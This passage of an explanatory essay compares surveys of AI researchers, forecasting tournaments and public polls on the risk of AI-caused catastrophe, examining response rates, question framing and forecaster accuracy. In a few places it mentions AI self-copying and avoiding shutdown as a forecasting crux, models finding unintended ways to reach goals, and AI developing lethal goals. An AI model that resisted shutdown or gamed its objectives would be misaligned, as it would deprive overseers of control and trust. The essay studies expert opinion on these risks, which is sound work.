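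The team borrowed some questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Among the public, 57% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks and 28% saw more risks. The gap was wider on whether AI could do any good at all, which 36% of the public and fewer than 1% of researchers doubted.

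The two groups agreed much more about harms. From a list of possible harms, both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was a loss of social contact among researchers and worse customer service among the public. The researchers came from all over the world and the public sample only from Britain, but researchers based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to researchers elsewhere. O'Donovan and colleagues asked only researchers the open question, so their survey doesn't show whether the public is more afraid of extinction than researchers are.

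According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's earlier and longer report, researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public: they think people's attitudes to AI come from a lack of knowledge. The list of harms gives this view little support, since people without technical training picked the same three dangers as the specialists.

### A top worry and a probability

A researcher in image recognition might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, perhaps a century from now, and a 95% chance that fake videos will distort elections within five years. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, she would answer 5%. If the London team asked what one thing worries her most, she would answer fake videos. Her answers are consistent, and she could be counted in both surveys' headline results.

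Her colleague puts the chance of extinction at only 1%, but he names it as his top worry because he thinks humanity could recover from anything else AI might do. He looks more worried than she does in the London survey and less worried in ESPAI, so you can't infer a person's answer to one survey from their answer to the other.

The London survey shows how much the form of a question matters. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked, 77% ticked misinformation, but only 8.8% named it when they had to give one worry in their own words. The lower figure doesn't mean that the other 91% of researchers are unconcerned about misinformation, and the 3% figure for existential risk needs the same caution.

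Some ESPAI respondents may have given a 5% chance of extinction without believing it in any way that affects how they think or act. A sceptic could argue that nobody who really believed it would worry more about fake videos than about extinction, since a 5% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to an expected loss of 400 million lives. But people rarely rank their worries by expected loss. A driver may accept a 1% chance of dying in a crash one day and still worry mostly about his mortgage. ESPAI's main question also had no deadline, and a danger that might be centuries away is easy to put out of mind.

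The two surveys can be roughly combined. In ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while in the London survey at most 7.4% named existential risk or alignment. If both samples represented the same profession, about half of all researchers would resemble the woman in the example. Similarly, more ESPAI respondents were concerned about false information than about a catastrophe caused by badly set goals.

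### How many people answered

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Katja Grace of AI Impacts puts it at 4% and contrasts it with 15% for ESPAI. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they counted at different stages, as the table shows. The table's percentages are shares of all the addresses each team wrote to.

| Stage | London survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
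| Addresses emailed | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

The London team's 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started, although it appears in a sentence about people who finished. Grace's 4% includes only those whose answers the team analysed. For her own survey, she counts everyone who answered at least one question and excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced, which raises the rate from 13.8% to 15%. The London paper gives no number for bounced emails, though some addresses from papers posted in 2020 had probably stopped working by 2024. Dividing the number of people who finished by the number of addresses emailed is fairer to both surveys, and by that measure ESPAI's response rate was about two and a half times as high.

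Grace also objects that the London team seems to have excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires, and that outsiders could not check how it chose its survey population. The 2026 paper, which came out after she wrote, largely answers both objections. It describes the sampling and explains that the team used only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which presumably accounts for the 1,058 missing questionnaires.

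A low response rate causes non-response bias only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Suppose that only 30% of all researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of respondents in ESPAI. With an overall response rate of 15%, 29% of these more worried researchers must then have answered the survey, but only 9% of the others. Such a large gap seems implausible, since the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

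The median is more sensitive to differences in response rates. It would fall below 5% if fewer than half of all researchers put the risk at 5% or more. A much smaller gap in response rates could hide this, such as just over 17% among researchers who put the risk that high and just under 13% among the rest. ESPAI is therefore good evidence that a large share of researchers see a substantial risk, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher does.

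Grace and colleagues tried to reduce response bias and measure what remained. Because payment attracts people with no special interest in the subject, they offered $50 each to one trial group and nothing to another. Many more of the paid group replied, so they then offered the money to everyone. They also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part.

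This last result partly supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. She ignored her invitation to take part, and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people who get less email. But senior respondents gave much the same estimates of the risk as others, so a shortage of them would hardly have changed the results. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their low response rate would make ESPAI's figures too low. These checks can't settle whether nonresponse skewed the results, because public profiles show where people work but not what they think about AI risk.

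O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders and assume some self-selection, but they report no comparison with people who did not respond. The distortion would have to be large to change their main conclusion. If the true share naming existential risk were 10%, people with that worry would have to have responded about a third as often as everyone else, and they had no obvious reason to avoid a survey about AI.

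### Framing and small probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object more to the questions AI Impacts asked in ESPAI than to who answered them. They argue that AI Impacts' questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part, complained to Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, objecting that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

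Dietterich is right that the question on the long-run effects of human-level AI assumes such AI will exist. But AI Impacts also asked simply for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. A respondent who thought human-level AI impossible could have answered 0% to that question. The median was again 5%, so the assumption can't have produced the figure.

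Van Erven's criticism is harder to answer. Grace concedes that it is not entirely clear what outcomes respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of their estimates. The popular version of the result, a 5% chance of extinction, is therefore a simplification. She argues more generally that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, even if others ask about different things.

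The criticism that probabilities hide disagreement applies more to headlines that give only the median than to the survey data. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report a median answer of 5% to the main extinction question and a mean of 16%, with the middle half of answers spanning 19 percentage points. One respondent in ten gave an outcome on the scale of extinction at least a 25% chance.

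Critics have also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that such work has been easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to survey respondents. Her better defence is that AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data, so outsiders can check whether the questions or the analysis favour one answer.

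Adamczewski, an outsider, shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) how much forecasts of when AI will match people depend on the wording of the questions and on the analysts' later choices. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how likely human-level AI was by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach certain levels. Grace and colleagues found that the first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second group 17. Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks, which had given a 50% date of 2047, with those about occupations, which had given 2116. He takes medians instead of means and gets 2073, though he has very low confidence that medians are the better choice.

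The extinction estimates look more stable than these dates, since all four wordings that AI Impacts used in 2023 gave medians of 5% or 10%. But all four asked for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't show how people would answer in a different format. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave a group of college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered with a percentage.

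Grace doubts that ESPAI's respondents overstated tiny risks in the same way. Someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant something tiny. As far as she knows, nobody else has found that examples of rare events make people lower their estimates so much. Researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk also gave estimates similar to or higher than those of other researchers. If the examples had such a large effect, their estimates should have been lower, because they would have met such examples already.

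These are good replies to the suggestion that people wrote 5% when they meant 0.0001%, but they are less persuasive if many respondents had no estimate in mind before they saw the question. Such a person might choose 5% because it sounds unlikely but not impossible, and might just as sincerely choose one in a million after reading about lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most college graduates, so they may be less susceptible to this effect, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

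### The researchers who had barely thought about it

Respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else. This is Grace's main evidence that worried people did not produce the 5% median. "Very little", the lowest option, came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Only about 10% of all respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought.

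This is strong evidence against one kind of selection, in which people take the survey to spread alarm about superhuman machines. Respondents who can't remember thinking about such machines did not take a 15-minute survey for that reason. The median would have been the same if AI Impacts had excluded every enthusiast's answers.

Excluding the enthusiasts does not correct for sceptics who declined to take part, as Dietterich did. Grace knows of a few such cases but thinks principled refusals are rare, which is plausible because few people left the survey after reaching the questions about extinction. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had not taken part, two of the 12 who replied gave reasons connected with their opinions about AI, but 12 replies are far too few to show how common such refusals are.

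The same result makes it harder to treat the 5% as expert knowledge. If one radiologist studied a scan, another barely glanced at it, and both gave the same probability of cancer, we would wonder whether the scan had influenced either of them. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and he must be right about those who had barely thought about the subject. They may have taken their estimates from the news or colleagues, or picked a round number out of habit.

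Researchers may know things about AI that bear on the risk even if they have never thought about extinction. For example, someone who has spent years watching models find unintended ways to reach a goal may have a well-founded sense that more powerful systems could go wrong. But the survey answers don't show whether such knowledge shaped the estimates. A simple test would be to ask physicists or biologists who had given the question equally little thought. If they also said 5%, knowledge of AI would probably have contributed little.

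The preprint gives a median of 9% for respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal. If studying the question improves people's judgement, this suggests that the usual figure is too low. But being worried also makes people think about a subject more, as Grace and colleagues point out, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. To separate them, AI Impacts would have to follow the same researchers for several years and see whether their estimates rose after they had studied the arguments.

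Most ESPAI respondents have no special interest in AI risk. Grace can use their answers to show that worried activists did not create the result. But people without a special interest in AI risk are also less likely to have studied it, so nobody can present those answers as the conclusion of specialists who have examined the evidence.

### What the surveys can establish

Both surveys are much better evidence about researchers than about AI. ESPAI refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes existential risk seriously. Grace considers this one of the main reasons to run the survey, because the public would have good grounds for reassurance if the claim were true. The London survey refutes the opposite exaggeration, that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

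Neither survey can show that the probability of catastrophe is 5%, or that it is negligible. Grace and colleagues write that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, and Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful study. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, since any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about what it will do. This is a good reason to collect researchers' guesses, but it isn't a reason to prefer them to other people's.

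The London result is even less suited to setting priorities. A government that ranked dangers by how many researchers named each one first would put hype above existential risk and almost ignore geopolitical conflict, which 0.2% named. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A count of top worries doesn't support that choice, because it doesn't measure how likely or severe each danger is, though there may be other good arguments for it.

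Better surveys could settle part of the dispute. A team could ask the same people for their top worry and for a probability, randomly vary whether they answer in percentages or odds, and ask what kind of catastrophe they have in mind. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether those who need more persuading to take part hold different views. These changes would show more accurately what researchers believe. Finding out whether they are right would still require funding the research Dietterich asks for, which examines each risk in detail.

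## The case for generalists and what forecasting tournaments show

Some critics think AI researchers are the wrong people to ask about catastrophe, because building a technology and foreseeing its consequences are different skills. They argue that historians, economists or practised forecasters may be better at foresight. Nobody has systematically scored historians' predictions about AI, so that part of the claim is untested. Practised forecasters have been giving probabilities for AI's progress and dangers since 2022, and some of their questions now have answers.

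### Inventors and the effects of their inventions

*Against Conflating Expertise*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares AI researchers to a master printing-press mechanic in Gutenberg's time, who would not have been the best person to predict how printing would change Europe. The essay suggests that the historian Yuval Noah Harari may be better prepared than the AI researcher Yann LeCun to explore AI's effects, because the question involves war, law, economics and ethics as well as algorithms. One reader asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had foreseen better than the inventors. People replied with the internet and nuclear weapons, and credited the Victorian novelist Wilkie Collins with the idea that mutual destruction could keep the peace.

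One farsighted novelist is weak evidence, because thousands of writers have imagined future wars and an advocate can pick one who turned out to be right. The physicists also did better than the example suggests. In June 1945, before the first nuclear test, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race. Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows that a builder can misjudge how society will use an invention, but not that a historian would have judged better.

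Superforecasters are the generalists with the strongest evidence of forecasting skill. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% during one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and they stayed accurate on geopolitical questions over several years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite past research in which subject experts forecast less accurately than people trained to combine varied information and guard against bias.

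But superforecasters built their record on questions that resolved within about two years, and human extinction is unlike anything they have forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, imagine a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. Success with elections is no reason to believe the prediction about aliens. This objection removes the generalists' claim to special authority, but it applies equally to every other group, including AI engineers, who have no record of forecasting extinction either.

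### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, compared the two kinds of judge in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

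According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they tested bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The idea is that people who work hard to find the truth will come closest to the answers of others doing the same. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for forecasts of human extinction from AI, because effort brings people closer to the truth only if there is useful evidence to find.

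The table shows the median estimates. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts in the last two rows specialize in the danger being estimated.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

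AI specialists thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The specialists also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Nuclear specialists also gave a figure more than seven times that of the superforecasters, so knowledge of AI alone may not explain the gap. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how fragile humanity is, and AI specialists have no special knowledge of that.

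Recruitment may also explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously. Still, their forecasts were not far from those of their profession, since the much larger 2023 ESPAI survey found a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years.

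Other experienced forecasters give higher estimates than the superforecasters. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points. That is close to the AI specialists' figure from the tournament. Because these generalists disagree, someone who wants to defer to generalists would have to decide which ones.

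According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce good shared predictions. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the forecaster had forgotten the reasoning behind it. Another suspected that having separate teams made people stubborn.

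### Why the two sides kept disagreeing

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, talking online and meeting by video call. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, the comparison can't show what typical experts or generalists think.

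Sceptics and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

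Lack of effort or understanding does not explain the result well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments accurately.

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred those that would resolve by 2030. In the institute's example, a concerned person starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Without that discovery, the estimate would have to rise to 29.7%, because 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%. A sceptic who starts at 1% might see the same chance of an alarming discovery that would raise the estimate to 3.4%, and would otherwise fall to 0.4%. The alarming discovery would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it well below the concerned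 person's estimate after the reassuring discovery.

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, roughly 5% of the disagreement. The other 95% cannot all be attributed to worldview, because the institute did not calculate how much several questions would settle together, and someone may yet find a better one. But the near-term economic effects of AI and many of its expected abilities, which people often argue about, turned out to be weak cruxes.

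Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

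The gap nearly closed over a longer period. The groups gave median probabilities of 40% and 30% that within 1,000 years AI would cause very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the longer deadline explains only part of the agreement. Still, many of the people the study labels sceptics expect AI to become dangerous eventually, and mainly doubt that it will happen this century.

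These estimates reflected different ways of thinking about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither technical knowledge of AI nor skill at forecasting elections settles which starting point is better.

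### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' forecasts with what happened. Four of the results concern AI. The first three rows of the table are standard language-model tests of competition mathematics, academic knowledge and comprehension of long texts. The last row is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

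| Milestone | Probability superforecasters gave to the actual result | Probability experts gave to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, because rapid improvement in language models produced all of them. They are more fairly read as showing that the experts were right about one important trend, which the superforecasters were slow to see. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but this would overstate the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

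Expecting rapid technical progress did not always make forecasts more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

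The tournament's participants showed some forecasting skill. They easily outperformed a sample of the educated public, and the median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The overall score therefore makes it hard to learn much about forecasting unprecedented change.

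The most important result for the dispute about AI risk is that more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of danger. The institute compared participants' short-run scores with their estimates of several long-term risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Neither side can therefore cite the tournament as evidence that the best forecasters share its view.

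### The expert panel and the progress of 2026

In June 2025 the institute began a regular survey of forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

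In the panel's first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed no systematic differences in their forecasts. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, though experts expected somewhat more progress where they differed. These results complicate the arguments both for and against relying on generalists. If economists and computer scientists make similar predictions about AI progress, it matters little which of them a government consults. But individual experts disagreed a great deal. Differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

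Experts disagreed widely in their forecasts about mathematics. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

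Some low estimates reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Even a correct solution might come too late to count by the earlier dates. Other forecasters gave low numbers because they doubted AI could do the mathematics. One expert in the field wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics "at all".

The panel's optimists had often relied on a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The sceptics could cite the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. He said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on the problems. The chief executive had an obvious interest in sounding impressive, but he also had access to unpublished work that most outsiders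 couldn't see.

Forecasters outside the panel also expected a long wait. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus (2024) for an AI independently solving a Millennium problem was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, though, and the question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster says that the Millennium question "didn't feel harder" than others, and that only people's accuracy could show whether it was harder. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence on unfamiliar tasks applies here too.

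Some of the panel's forecasts proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three, so ability had improved less than the scores suggest.

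A similar thing happened in spring 2026 with forecasts of how long a software task AI can complete, which METR measures by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record for tasks completed 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

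Some forecasts have been accurate or too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a separate survey was about right on benchmark scores for 2025, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

Superforecasters' reputation depends on revising their views when evidence arrives, and they have since changed their minds about AI progress more than the experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026 of how important AI will be by 2040. On its ten-level scale, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expert forecast rose by 0.20 levels to 8.06, and the average superforecaster forecast rose by 0.39 to 7.89. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour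 software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Among those who expected artificial general intelligence this century, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's latest estimates, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts also estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

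| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures link the speed of progress to the danger, which the 2022 tournament did not do. An expert might accept the bottom row and, for simplicity, assume that only these two kinds of progress are possible. With a 25% chance of rapid progress, the risk by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the events of 2026 raise that chance to 75%, the risk becomes 8%. Experts who underestimated AI progress should therefore raise their estimates of the danger, unless they have also learned something reassuring. But the size of the increase depends on the 2% and 10% figures, which no event so far has tested.

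### Why three years of accuracy tell us little about 2100

The known results concern what AI can do, but participants in the 2023 study agreed that it would become very capable. They disagreed about AI's goals and about how people would respond. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether governments would act on a warning.

Records are also poor at revealing errors about very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1% and would put a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts differ in quality on only 1% of questions, and luck on the rest hides the difference. With a logarithmic score, which depends on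 the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take roughly a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

That number is so large partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability of 1% or less. About 1,000 such events would then be enough, or some 100,000 questions in total. That is a thousand times fewer, but still far more than the tournament's 38 results. Scores like these therefore can't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% is too high by a factor of 100.

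Extrapolating from past harm does not solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, whereas the worry is about future ones.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show which group understands AI development better over eight years, a more useful test than three years, but will leave the remaining 70 years of the forecast period untested.

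### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They see three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for extinction by AI. An astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a huge one, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. The third way is personal judgement, and a forecaster who can't explain a judgement is asking people to trust a track record that doesn't cover the subject.

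Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a bare figure of 5% does not provide such reasons, even if the forecaster is sincere. They still think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

Katja Grace replied to critics of ESPAI that governments can't avoid guessing. Her reply applies here too, and a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point against them. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They could point to their recommendation of policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But "negligible" is itself a rough probability, and someone who thinks the risk is large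 would ask whether those policies are enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection in advance by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it comes from a view about liberty, and someone who cared more about preventing irreversible harm could place the burden on the companies. Their criticism is stronger against officials who treat a survey median as a measurement than against those who try several probabilities to see whether their decision changes.

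Another reader of the essay raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Policymakers need to know how much a law would reduce the danger, but a single probability of catastrophe already includes the forecaster's guess about which laws will pass. In the 2023 study, for example, three concerned participants lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention. A legislator who relaxed because of the lower estimates would be withdrawing the attention that led to them.

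In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposes reporting ignorance separately. Lohn's example is a die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, you could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only that one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6.

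A 25% estimate of AI catastrophe could come from someone who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, with no ignorance. It could also come from someone who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and 99.6% ignorant, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) is also 25%. The first person has good grounds for a specific policy, while the second mainly has grounds for more research and for keeping options open. Lohn's method does not improve anyone's evidence, and experts would still have to judge how ignorant they are, but it would give a legislator information that the tournament's medians leave out.

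Some decisions may not depend on the exact probability. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, want to see a method behind even a 1% estimate before any government acts on it, because with billions of lives at stake, that estimate could seem to justify stopping AI development.

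## How public opinion on AI danger has changed and what shapes it

Pollsters usually ask whether people are concerned about AI, whether it does more harm than good or whether it is developing too fast. They rarely ask how likely a catastrophe is. Most of the repeated questions come from the United States, and *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British studies, warns against generalising from them. Americans became much more uneasy about AI between 2022 and 2023. But the share concerned that AI would end the human race was about the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023.

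### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), Pew reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. That share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Meanwhile, the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

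The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious explanation for the jump, though the series can't prove it. Part of the rise since 2021 may come from a change in the question's wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "computer programs" and gave the harmless examples of recognising speech and pictures.

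Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a different trend. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. It changed most among adults under 30, rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Respondents could also say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% of all adults chose that answer in 2026.

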